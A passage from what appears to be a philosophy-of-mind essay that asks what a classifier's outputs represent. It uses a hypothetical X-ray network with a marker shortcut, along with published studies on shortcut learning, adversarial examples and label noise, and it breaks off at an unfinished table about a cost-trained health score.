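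One reply is that receptors do have a job. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes a receptor as something "set up to be set off by a stimulus", whose signals have the job of coordinating an organism's behaviour with its surroundings. This excludes smoke and rust, which nothing set up, but seems to include the firing pin, since a gunsmith set it up to respond to the trigger. The paper avoids this result by considering only living organisms, but that also excludes the X-ray network. To include the network but not the firing pin, we would need a reason to count training but not gunsmithing as the right kind of setting up, which returns us to the teleosemantic dispute about functions. Akagi's paper accepts that it is absurd to say a firing pin represents something, but doubts that Ramsey has described cognitive scientists' practice charitably.

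Ward (2026) draws from Ramsey the lesson that we should separate the question of what makes a state function as a representation from the question of what it represents if it does. The dispute over whether the output represents the marker or pneumonia concerns only the second question. Settling it would not answer Alfred, who denies that the output functions as a representation.

It also matters whether we mean the whole network or its parts. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the relational sense, a scientific model represents its target, as a scale model represents a bridge. In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and AI research, a pattern of activity is a representation if it has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. Duede considers it trivial that neural networks contain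 representations in the functional sense. Ramsey sees this triviality as a problem. He complains that "representation" has come to mean little more than an inner state with effects, so that a theory of the mind without representations has become almost impossible to imagine.

Duede argues that a trained network represents its target in the relational sense, because people take the values in its first and last layers to denote states of that target. On this view, the X-ray network is a model of patients that misrepresents some of them. Alfred can accept this, since people's interpretation supplies the relation. Duede makes a much weaker claim about the layers in between. Nearly every term in a simple regression equation stands for something, such as a person's height or weight, but the available evidence doesn't justify believing the same of a network's hidden units and weights. Duede therefore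 compares the network to a highly idealized model. For example, physicists have modelled flowing liquids with particles that hop around a grid in discrete time steps, and it would be a mistake to look in a real liquid for something that matches each grid point.

### Does content explain success?

Egan argues in *How to Think about Mental Content* that a scientist who calls a brain cell an edge detector is usually only choosing a convenient description. In her view, the core of a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes, how it computes it, and which facts about the normal environment make that computation useful. Talk of edges or faces belongs to what she calls an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematics to the ability that people wanted to understand.

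Egan illustrates this with an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate has states that vary with shadows instead, and these help its owner see just as well. A textbook writer tries to serve both planets by saying that Visua represents "edgedows", a category covering edges and shadows. Sales fall because readers on each planet have to translate the term back into "edges" or "shadows". Egan uses the story to argue that writers choose contents to suit their readers. She calls it "something of a fool's errand" to look for the single correct content of a frog's signal.

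For the X-ray network, the core theory specifies the function from brightness values to softmax values, as well as who uses markers and where the sick patients go. A doctor adds the gloss "pneumonia", and a supervisor checking her technicians' work adds "marker". Egan holds that misrepresentation exists only relative to a task, so the network misrepresents patients under the doctor's gloss but makes no mistakes under the supervisor's.

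Egan holds that a mechanism's inputs and outputs represent numbers, whatever its surroundings, so she doesn't deny content altogether. If a faulty chip produced 0.3 where the network's function gives 0.8, the output would misrepresent a number, even if 0.3 happened to fit the patient better. At hospital C, where the chips work, the network computes its function correctly but still gives wrong results for patients.

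Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, answers Egan on her own terms. She requires two things of any content that is part of the explanation and not just a gloss:

1. It must be essential, so that a change in content would be a change in the system itself.
2. A natural relation must determine it, not the scientist's need to communicate.

Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that content meets them in Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition. On this reading, relations of encoding and decoding determine what the brain states represent. Their content depends on which differences the system can discriminate and decode, not on how researchers find it convenient to describe the system.

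If this is right about faces, content is not always a gloss. It gives less support to the claim that the X-ray network's output has content of its own. The network can discriminate marked films from unmarked ones, but it can't discriminate sick patients from healthy ones among the marked films, so the first half of the test suggests that the output represents the marker rather than illness. The second half hardly applies, because no later part of the network decodes the output.

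Egan also has a reply to the broader claim that content explains success. Her core theory already includes facts about the environment. The network was right about 800 patients because it responded to a marker that went with pneumonia in 80% of cases, and it does badly at hospital C because nobody there uses markers. This explains both the success and the failure without assuming that the output is about anything. It also weakens Shea's argument that a purely causal description leaves out why a system succeeds, since we can add the missing facts about the world without attributing content to the output. Defenders of content would have to show that their explanation adds something. Heemskerk's case study attempts this for the brain, and defenders would have to make the same case for classifiers from the network's own workings.

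### Standing in for a concept

Even engineers who share Alfred's outlook find it natural to say that a network has learned the concept of a dog. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) offers a way to explain the network's success without granting that it has the concept. Part of a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in all of those tasks but not in at least one task outside the set. In the same way, a person can vote as a colleague's proxy at one meeting without taking over the rest of her job.

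Boge sets a fairly modest standard for concepts, which must be stable but open to revision and able to combine with other concepts. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to combine one representation of that animal with two different ideas. People can also enrich a concept by connecting it to others, as a student does after starting a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics". Boge doubts that a network trained to minimize one fixed loss can do this, and adds that concepts may require consciousness, of which current networks show little evidence. He presents these as reasons for caution and expects the case that networks have real concepts to become stronger as they take in more kinds of input.

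A doctor's concept of pneumonia lets her recognise the disease on a film, expect a fever, prescribe a drug and change her mind when a test comes back negative. The X-ray network's output can serve only the first of these purposes, and it often disagrees with the correct diagnosis. By Boge's definition, it is therefore not a proxy for the concept of pneumonia in the task of sorting those films. It is a proxy for the concept of the marker, as long as no coin appears on a film. The network that responds to cloudy patches in the lungs would come closer to being a proxy for the concept of pneumonia.

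It is easy for a system to have a proxy in this sense. Boge thinks an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for the concept of a person, because its makers built it that way. He finds neural networks special because they develop proxies nobody designed. The same state may stand in for one concept in some tasks and for another in others, so under this definition the choice of content depends on the choice of tasks. For Alfred this is an advantage, since people choose the tasks.

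Boge worries that a network may succeed by using proxies for features that no researcher has a concept for. This seems awkward for the view that people supply all the content, since here they have none to supply. But if a network's high outputs went with patients who died within a year, a doctor could use those outputs as evidence that a patient was in danger, even if she couldn't name the feature behind them. The evidence view can explain this case without attributing content to the network that nobody can express.

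## Which of several correlated properties an output represents

The X-ray network misclassified one in five of the original patients if its outputs represent whether pneumonia is present, but none if they represent whether the marker is present. Philosophers have argued over the same difficulty since the 1980s, using the example of a frog, or in some versions a toad, that snaps at small, dark, moving things.

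### Flies and dark specks

Fodor supposed, for the sake of argument, that the flies near the frog are exactly the small, dark, moving things near it. Snapping at flies would then have fed earlier frogs as well as snapping at dark specks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we could equally well call the frog's visual system a fly detector or a speck detector. But if the content depends on which description we choose, it is not a natural fact about the frog. The choice also determines whether a frog that snaps at a dark pellet has made a mistake.

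The problem remains without Fodor's assumption, because natural selection favours a trait for a series of effects. The encyclopedia's example is a population of antelope with an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The antelope took up more oxygen, so they could move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture, grew healthier and had more young. Each of these effects helped to spread the trait, so each could arguably be called its function. Similarly, the frog's visual system responded to specks, which helped the frog to catch them and so get food.

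Millikan picks out the step in this series that feeds the frog, while Neander picks out the visual system's response to specks. Neander also appeals to mainstream theories of perception, on which vision registers an object's surface features before its deeper properties. On those theories, if the frog's first visual signal meant "food", it would skip the stage of registering surface features.

The philosopher Carolyn Price defends Millikan's approach by arguing that we attribute contents to make sense of what an animal does. In her view, avoiding predators is a better reason for the kimu to climb their hill than seeing something red. By the same reasoning, food is a better reason to snap than a dark speck. So the two sides disagree partly about whether content should explain how an animal sees or why it acts.

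Millikan's answer can also be too specific. A diseased fly does the frog no good, and neither does a healthy fly with a crow beside it. Neander objects that the frog's signal would then have to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the signal could mean this only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to something that carried that information, and nothing in front of the frog carries it. This reply gives the signal's producer a larger role in fixing its content, which brings Millikan somewhat closer to Neander.

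### What each theory implies for the X-ray network

The frog's food and the dark speck are the same object, but the marker is on the plate and the pneumonia is in the patient's lungs. The marker and the pneumonia are correlated only because of how two hospitals work.

On the informational theories, the output represents the marker, because it correlates more strongly with the marker than with the disease. Dretske's later theory gives the same result. In his rat example, the light corresponds to the marker and the food to the annotation, and the rat's state represents the light.

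Neander's theory also seems to imply that the output represents the marker, though this depends on why hospital A has more pneumonia. The network doesn't respond to anything in the lungs, so training can't have favoured it for doing so. But if ambulances take suspected cases to hospital A, the disease is one of the causes of a patient's film having a marker, and therefore of the high output. Neander's second condition, which moves content from reflected light to the object that reflects it, might then move content from the marker to the disease. If hospital A merely serves a district where pneumonia is common, the disease doesn't cause the marker to appear, and the output still represents the marker. It is odd for an output's meaning to depend on where ambulances take patients, but this may be unavoidable in a theory based on causes.

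On Millikan's theory, the output represents pneumonia if its consumer is a treatment queue that does some good by moving sick patients forward. If hospitals A and B shared such a queue, 400 of the 500 patients it moved forward would have pneumonia. Her reply about the crow doesn't clearly exclude this result, because the network is sensitive to something that carries a little information about pneumonia.

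Shea's theory also favours pneumonia, if it applies at all. Shea looks for the correlation that directly explains the system's success. The correlation with the marker explains why the network sorted 800 patients correctly only because markers correlated with pneumonia, so the correlation with pneumonia is the direct explanation. However, the theory requires a task function, and a network that responds to a single bright patch may not be robust enough to have one. On Cappelen and Dever's account, the output represents what the staff recorded, which was pneumonia. Buckner's forward-looking theory does not apply because it excludes supervised training.

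| Position | A high output represents | False outputs among the 1,000 | False outputs at hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational theories | the marker | 0 | none |
| Dretske's later theory | the marker | 0 | none |
| Neander | the marker, or pneumonia if illness sends patients to hospital A | 0 or 200 | none or half |
| Millikan, with the shared queue | pneumonia | 200 | half |
| Shea, if the network has a task function | pneumonia | 200 | half |
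| Cappelen and Dever | pneumonia | 200 | half |
| Alfred | nothing | 0, since no output is true or false | none, for the same reason |

Some philosophers have tried to avoid choosing among the properties. Nicholas Agar gives the frog's signal the content "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes every property that helped cause the selection. The equivalent for the network would be "pneumonia in a patient whose film has a marker". A high output would be false of the 100 healthy patients at hospital A, but a low output would be true of the 100 sick patients at hospital B, whose films have no marker. The network would have made 100 errors, none of them at hospital C. This result is unattractive because it counts the network as right about sick patients it failed to detect.

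Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, suggests that a teleosemantic theory can allow a state to have several contents at once. He calls these "content candidates" and stresses that a theory may leave a state with two or three of them without letting it mean just anything. If pneumonia and the marker are both candidates, 800 of the network's outputs are correct on both readings, and 200 are correct on only one. An output can still be wrong on both readings, for example if a coin on the plate produces a high output for a healthy patient.

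The drawback is that this theory gives no answer for the 200 patients in dispute. Bergman could reply that a theory of content should account for the contents people attribute, and that when people attribute different contents, a theory that allows both may be correct. This reply seems reasonable for the X-ray network, since engineers who found the marker could sensibly call the network either a bad pneumonia detector or a good marker detector.

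### Shortcuts in real classifiers

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem. Their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks trained to detect pneumonia worked at hospitals that had not supplied their training X-rays. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), describes metal tokens that mark the left or right side of the body. These tokens often appeared in a way specific to each site, which made it trivial to identify the hospital system from the X-ray.

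The preprint also reports a rule that ignored the images and scored patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system. On films from two of the systems, this rule had an AUC of 0.861. Our network in effect applies the same kind of rule. Its AUC is 0.80 for hospitals A and B together and 0.5, or chance, at hospital C. Training and testing at one hospital might not solve the problem, because the hospital may use one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients, and a network could learn to distinguish the scanners.

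*Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) quotes Zech and colleagues' warning that tests at the hospitals that supplied the training data may overstate performance elsewhere. It also describes a model for COVID-19 scans whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% when tested across datasets. Results like this show that something in the training data didn't carry over, but not which feature the network was using.

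Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for the features themselves in foundation models, which are large networks that other programs build on. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays taken between 1992 and 2015 with 535 from a newer online collection that included COVID-19 patients. A medical model called PubMedCLIP turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a small classifier learned to detect COVID-19 from these lists. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged so that X-rays with and without COVID-19 counted equally. It was right about all the older X-rays, none of which could show COVID-19, but in the online collection it wrongly reported the disease in 40% of the patients who didn't have it.

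Kauffmann and colleagues then traced which parts of two films made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. In the pairs of COVID-19 patients they present, the similarity came from writing that appeared on both films. The paper's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by pawing the ground. According to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*, the horse gave correct results but reached them another way, which depended on his trainer's presence.

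The researchers found similar behavior in general-purpose models. A classifier built on one of these, CLIP, sorted pictures of eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, relying partly on a logo in the corner of some pictures of garbage trucks. When the researchers inserted a logo into every picture, accuracy fell to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the garbage truck itself, but with pictures of fish they responded to the people in the picture. When the researchers kept only pictures with people in them and balanced the kinds of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins.

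These classifiers learned from the same annotated pictures of trucks, so on the anchoring account an output for "garbage truck" represents garbage trucks whichever model the classifier is built on. On the informational theories, however, two classifiers that give the same answer for nearly every picture may represent different things. The added logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points, so the classifier can't be responding to the logo alone. Its output may correlate best with trucks, with logos or with some mixture that has no name. This difficulty doesn't show up in the X-ray example because that network responds to only one feature.

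Kauffmann and colleagues tested models that are several years old, and newer ones may rely less on writing. But they attribute CLIP's reliance on it to its training to match pictures with text, a task that writing in a picture often makes easier. Writing would help any model trained the same way. Shen and colleagues' 2026 analysis traced predictions of race mainly to catheters and other signs of treatment, which suggests that newly trained medical networks also still learn from such cues.

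### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks also respond to patterns that, unlike a logo or a marker, people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) describes a photograph of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers altered it too slightly for people to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or constructed so that a network gives an answer that looks plainly wrong to people. Physical objects can also be used this way. Stickers on a stop sign made a network classify it as a yield sign, and a pair of patterned glasses made face-recognition software identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

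Tiny changes can have a large effect because networks add up thousands of numbers. Suppose a unit multiplies each of an image's 50,176 brightness values by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, someone raises each pixel by 0.01 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where its weight is negative. Every pixel now pushes the score in the same direction, and the score rises by

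50,176 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 5

With two output positions, a rise of 5 in one score can move its softmax value from 0.08 to 0.92. Real networks have many layers and do more than add, but Buckner reports that researchers eventually traced much of the problem to small differences accumulating in this way.

An adversarial example designed to fool one network often fools others, which even give the same wrong answer. Many researchers first assumed that such images exploited noise a network had memorized from its training images, but that didn't explain the shared mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019. They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, annotated each picture with that wrong category, and trained a new network only on these pictures. To a person, the training set would look like dogs annotated as cats, and so on. Yet the new network did well on ordinary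 pictures, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur with real cats. When Ilyas and colleagues instead removed such patterns from the training pictures, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

This makes it less obvious that the network was wrong about the panda. It was wrong if its output represents gibbons, but it may have been right if the output represents a pattern that usually occurs with gibbons, because the researchers had added that pattern to the image. The same choice arises between pneumonia and the marker, except that nobody can identify the pattern.

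Buckner accepts that these patterns are more than noise, but he argues that they may be artefacts rather than real features of the things in the pictures. Artefacts are useful for prediction but come partly from the way a system processes its input. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where a light source is, although there was no glowing ring in the air. Buckner himself used to get a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision, when he cycled through a certain German forest in bright sun. He got it nowhere else during his time in Germany, so the aura was a perfect predictor that he was in the forest, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

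But a pattern can be real even if people can't perceive it. Some birds have an extra kind of colour-detecting cell and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. We would not call those contrasts artefacts of the birds' eyes. Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on our purposes. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so for his audience they were part of the picture, though a viewer could still mistake one for a weapon firing.

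If the pattern in the altered panda photograph is real, we can say that the network detected it correctly and that the mistake lies in the step from the pattern to the animal. If the pattern is an artefact, there may be nothing in the scene that the network detected, and this description is much less appealing. Buckner remarks that adversarial examples usually have no "ground truth", meaning no fact about what they really depict. This is plausible for images that a computer generated from scratch, but less plausible for the panda, because the original is a photograph of a panda and a change too small to see hardly alters what it depicts.

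A 2019 experiment by Zhou and Firestone suggests another way to describe the mistake. They showed people images that looked like nonsense and asked which category a computer would choose, and people guessed correctly more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that networks may judge what things look like much as people do, but lack the means to distinguish how a thing looks from what it is. An output of "gibbon" might then mean only that the image looks like a gibbon. That would be a proximal content, or one close to the input, while a distal content would concern the animal itself.

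A theory of content shouldn't exclude invisible patterns merely because they seem unnatural to us, since Ilyas and colleagues found that some are useful for prediction. Buckner compares excluding them on these grounds with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, yet we expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine thought that evolution had given us a sense of which properties to generalize from, since creatures that generalized from the wrong ones tended to die. His explanation accounts for why green seems natural to us, but it doesn't show that other properties are useless for prediction.

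### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for deciding whether part of a network represents a property:

1. Information: the part's activity carries information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activity to misrepresent the property.

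Harding intends these as building blocks for different theories to adapt, not as a complete definition. Her examples come from language. Suppose a network wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that the network misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation can be true only if something in the network represents parts of speech and misrepresented that of "waltzes".

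Harding tests the first condition with a probe, which must succeed on new examples. In the X-ray network, a probe on the unit that responds to the bright patch would identify the marker every time and pneumonia in 80% of cases. Both properties could pass if the required accuracy is low enough.

A successful probe also doesn't establish which property it has detected. Räz (2022) points out in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* that researchers usually identify a network's concepts from samples, and any sample fits more than one concept. For example, a network trained to recognise scenes developed a unit that responded to aeroplanes in pictures of airfields and hangars. An aeroplane is also a tube with wings, so the unit could represent that concept instead. Räz suggests comparing the results of several methods, which can increase our confidence in an interpretation but can't prove it.

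To test the second condition, a researcher intervenes on the internal state so that it carries less information about the property, leaves it otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the network performs worse. Since nobody knows in advance how the later layers use the state, Harding requires the intervention to reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly approximate those layers. In the X-ray network, we could fix the patch unit at the same middle value for every film, so that the output was 0.5 in both positions for every patient. The average loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.69, so the network was using the information the unit carried.

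This intervention removes the information about the marker and about pneumonia together. No change to the unit could remove only one, because the unit carries information about pneumonia only by carrying information about the marker. Harding recognises that an intervention aimed at one property may disturb another. For example, to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves", a language model may use one state that carries information about both which nouns are plural and the sentence's structure. Researchers can sometimes separate two such properties in a large network, but they can't in ours.

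On Harding's third condition, a state is incorrect if it leads the later parts of the network to treat an input as having a property that it lacks. To apply this to the 100 healthy patients at hospital A, we first have to say whether the network treats them as sick or as having marked films. Harding avoids the problem by specifying the task in advance. If the task is to detect pneumonia, the network misrepresents these patients. She adds that theories differ on whether failures caused by a change in surroundings, such as the move to hospital C, count as misrepresentation. On theories like Neander's, they usually don't if the system is working as it always did.

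Other researchers have dropped the third condition, the possibility of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for identifying beliefs in language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation need not include it, because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures. It also objects to making representation relative to a task in a general theory. Harding's verdict on the X-ray network depends on that relativity. The possibility of error alone wouldn't settle what the output represents, because the output can be wrong about pneumonia and, if a coin on the plate resembles the marker, about the marker too.

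### Adding and removing the marker

An engineer can also edit the films instead of the network. She pastes the image of a marker into a healthy patient's film from hospital B, and paints over the marker in a sick patient's film from hospital A so that the corner matches its surroundings. As a check, she goes back to the original films and leaves the corners unchanged, but puts a sick patient's lungs in the healthy patient's film and a healthy patient's lungs in the sick patient's film.

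| Film | Original value for pneumonia | After changing the marker | After changing the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient, hospital B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sick patient, hospital A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The results show that the marker's image causes the high output and that the lungs make no difference. This was less clear from the training data, where the marker and the disease usually occurred together. A real network would probably respond to both changes, so the engineer would have to compare the sizes of the two responses. She should also paste in a plain square of film to check whether the network is responding to the edges of the patch.

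Supporters of every theory can accept this table. Someone who thinks that the output represents the marker will say that it represented the marker correctly after each change. Cappelen and Dever can say that the test explains why the network makes false claims about pneumonia. Similarly, a witness may identify the wrong man as a thief because he is wearing the thief's hat. If she changes her answer when we change the hats, we learn that the hat caused her to say "That's the thief", but her statement is still about the thief and still false. Alfred can add that the network, unlike the witness, was not making a claim.

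Buckner recommends a different kind of intervention to distinguish real features from artefacts, which tests whether changing the feature would change the thing we want to control. For instance, if altering a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folds, that would be strong evidence that the pattern isn't just an artefact. The marker fails this test for pneumonia because placing one on the plate doesn't make anyone ill. Doctors therefore can't treat the disease by changing the marker, but an output could still represent the marker, just as a thermometer can show a fever even though cooling the thermometer won't cure it.

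The engineer's test doesn't determine whether the output represents the marker or the bright patch. When she pasted an image of a marker into the healthy patient's film, there had been no metal on the plate, so the output was false of that film if it represents a metal marker but true if it represents a bright patch. She could try a plastic marker that X-rays pass through, which would leave no patch and produce a low output. That would confirm that markers affect the output only through the patch, but not that the output represents the patch rather than the marker. We see a chair across the room even though it affects us only through the light it reflects.

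## Wrong annotations in the training data

In the X-ray example, staff annotated all 1,000 training films correctly, but real training data contain two kinds of error. Some are scattered mistakes, such as a clerk entering pneumonia for a patient who had heart failure. In other data, every annotation records something other than the property the engineers name, such as what a patient's treatment cost instead of how ill the patient was. Checking these records would find nothing to correct if each cost was entered accurately, as it can be.

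### Pat's three mistakes

Cappelen and Dever discuss a few labelling mistakes in another version of the SmartCredit story. A programmer called Pat goes through old bank records, marking people who defaulted on their loans as high risk and people who repaid as low risk. Among thousands of customers, she mistakenly marks three who repaid, A, B and C, as high risk. Has she coded the cases for being high risk, or for being either high risk or one of A, B and C?

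Cappelen and Dever describe two rules for determining what the output represents. Under the first, which we can call the shared-property rule, it represents the property that the cases with the same code actually share. Under the second, the intended-property rule, it represents the property that the coder meant to indicate.

Applied strictly, the shared-property rule can't make "high risk" the content of the output, because A, B and C are not high risk. "High risk or one of A, B and C" does fit every case. The two contents differ only if A, B or C applies again, since no new customer is one of the three. If SmartCredit then gives A a high value, the output is false if its content is "high risk" and true if its content is "high risk or one of A, B and C". With the second content, the network would be correct even when it repeats Pat's mistake. "Marked as high risk by Pat" also fits every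 case. But if the output meant that, it would be false of Lucie however badly she managed her money, because Pat never marked her file.

Kripke's account of "gold" suggests a repair. Even if a few of the first samples were pyrite, the word still applied to the substance that almost all of them shared. Cappelen and Dever's later formulations also select the simplest property that fits the codes well, and "high risk" is simpler than a list of exceptions. With both changes, the shared-property rule seems to give the natural answer. But in nearly all of Pat's cases, the shared property is that the customer defaulted. A careful borrower who lost her job in a recession may have defaulted on a loan that was low risk when the bank made it. So even Pat's correct codes record that the customer defaulted, although she means that the loan was high risk.

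Because the bank's records don't contain enough cases, Pat also invents some customers and uses her financial knowledge to decide which of them would default. Only her judgement makes these codes right or wrong. Suppose all the cases were invented and Pat wrongly believed that people who rent their homes are bad payers. The network would learn to give renters high values. Under the intended-property rule, those values would be false statements about the risk of lending to reliable tenants, but under the shared-property rule they would be fairly accurate statements about whom Pat would distrust.

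On the informational theories, Pat's codes matter only through their effect on the weights. Three wrong codes among thousands hardly change the weights, so the output correlates with default about as well as it would have without them. If Pat had invented every case, the output would represent whatever it correlates with best, perhaps renting.

Teleosemanticists can also disregard the three slips. Dretske's rat still learns about the light if the food dispenser misfires a few times. Training strengthened SmartCredit's connections because they usually led to outputs that matched defaults, and three rewards for other outputs don't change that explanation. But if all the cases had been invented, training would have rewarded only agreement with Pat.

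### How common the slips are

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong annotations in ten collections of images, text and sound used to test classifiers. For each item, a trained program estimated the probability of every category without having learned from that item's annotation. The researchers flagged the items for which the program gave a different category a much higher probability than the annotated one. Five online workers then examined each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they examined only a sample. If fewer than three of the five accepted the annotation, the researchers counted it as wrong.

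About half of the flagged annotations failed this check. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that on average at least 3.3% of the annotations in these collections are wrong. The estimates range from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches). For ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, the estimate is about 6%.

The workers saw only items that a program had flagged. When experts examined a sample of the other ImageNet photographs, they rejected the annotation in 16% of them, which raises the estimate for the whole test set to nearly 20%. But in more than half of the photographs with rejected annotations, both the annotation and another category fitted, which suggests that the rate of plain mistakes, such as calling a cat a dog, is well below 20%.

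Many of the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, Northcutt and colleagues note that annotators are more likely to record a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. Networks can learn these patterns. The researchers compared 34 networks on the ImageNet photographs whose annotations the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first under the original annotations but 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first.

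Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks reproduce more of the annotators' errors, though they leave open whether this comes from the training data or from researchers choosing designs for years by their scores on a faulty test. The way they selected photographs may also have exaggerated the effect. They used ResNet-50 to flag the photographs, and counted an annotation as corrected when the workers preferred ResNet-50's answer. Similar networks, such as ResNet-18, would tend to do well on such a set.

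Habits of this kind are harder to handle with the shared-property rule than Pat's slips were. Suppose annotators always label tigers photographed from behind as cheetahs, and a network learns to do the same. The photographs in the cheetah category then all show either a cheetah or a tiger from behind. This is a shared property rather than an arbitrary list of exceptions, and the network's output correlates with it better than with cheetahs. The network may therefore be right about the tigers under the informational theories and the shared-property rule. Under the intended-property rule, it is wrong about them because the annotators meant "cheetah".

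### Being right when the annotation is wrong

Networks can learn from data with far more random mistakes than these collections contain. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly annotated digits for each correctly annotated digit from MNIST. Because some random annotations are right by chance, about 11 in every 101 were correct, compared with about 10 if all had been random. A network trained on this mixture recognised more than 90% of new digits. Another network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after training with ten random annotations for each correct one.

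The explanation is that random mistakes mostly cancel out. Suppose there are *K* categories, a proportion *η* of the annotations are wrong, and the wrong ones are spread evenly over the other categories. For a picture of a seven, the annotation "7" then has a share of 1 − *η*, and each wrong digit has a share of *η*/(*K* − 1). The right digit is still the most common annotation as long as

1 − *η* > *η* / (*K* − 1), which is the same as *η* < (*K* − 1) / *K*

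The limit is 90% for ten digits, and Rolnick and colleagues' mixture was just below it at 89%. For two categories, the limit is 50%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that below this limit, certain kinds of network approach the best possible accuracy as the number of training examples grows.

The amount of data matters in practice. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correctly annotated digits to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random annotations for each correct one, but about 10,000 when there were fifty.

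The same reasoning explains how a network's output can contradict one of its training annotations and be correct. Suppose the X-ray network can't tell apart 100 films of healthy patients, and a clerk has recorded pneumonia for three of them. The average loss is lowest when the network puts 0.03 in position 1 for all 100. The screen then shows "no pneumonia: 97%" for each patient, including the three with the wrong annotation. The loss for each of those three is about 3.5, compared with 0.03 for each of the others, even though the network has classified all 100 correctly.

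A large network might instead memorize the three films by a detail unique to each, such as a scratch. It would then match all 100 annotations and be wrong about three patients.

Engineers consider a network that memorized the clerk's mistakes less accurate than one that did not. The reverse would be true if a high output meant "this film's annotation is 1". Northcutt and colleagues relied on the same judgement when they treated a program's disagreement with an annotation as a reason to suspect the annotation. The standard for an output is therefore not the annotation of the film in question.

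The network disagreed with the clerk because its output followed the annotations of similar films, so its success doesn't show that the disease is the standard for judging the output. When mistakes are scattered, the usual annotation for such films matches what is wrong with the patients, and the network's success fits either standard. The two standards give different answers when staff repeat the same mistake. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by directing more of the wrong annotations to particular digits. The networks still classified digits well when the right digit was at least slightly more common in the annotations than any wrong one, but not when a wrong digit was about as common. Similarly, if staff record every case of heart failure as pneumonia, the network will learn to give heart failure a high output for pneumonia, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

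Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after its initial training, until its classifications conflict with many of the original annotations. Doctors might discover that it has become better at finding cancer than the people who annotated its training cases. They might instead discover that "cancer" lumps together unrelated conditions and that the program's category is sounder. Or the program might have come to detect a feature of the blood with no medical interest.

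In the first case, it is natural to say that the program corrected its teachers about cancer. This description requires the content to have stayed the same while the program's behaviour changed. In the second, we could describe its outputs either as false statements about cancer or as true statements about the new category. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until people decide how to talk about these programs.

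### A health score trained on costs

Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues examined the best-known case of consistent substitution in 2019. American health systems used a commercial score to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. The developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. When the researchers trained versions of the score on measures of health instead of total cost, more Black patients received the highest scores.

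In a simplified example with invented figures, a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each of a white patient's chronic conditions and $1,600 on each of a Black patient's. A network learns to predict next year's spending perfectly from diagnoses and past bills. The engineers don't enter anyone's race, but the past bills reflect the difference in spending. The screen labels the prediction "health need", and every patient with a score of 8,000 or more gets extra care.

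| Chronic conditions | Score, white patient | Score, Black patient |
|---|---|---|
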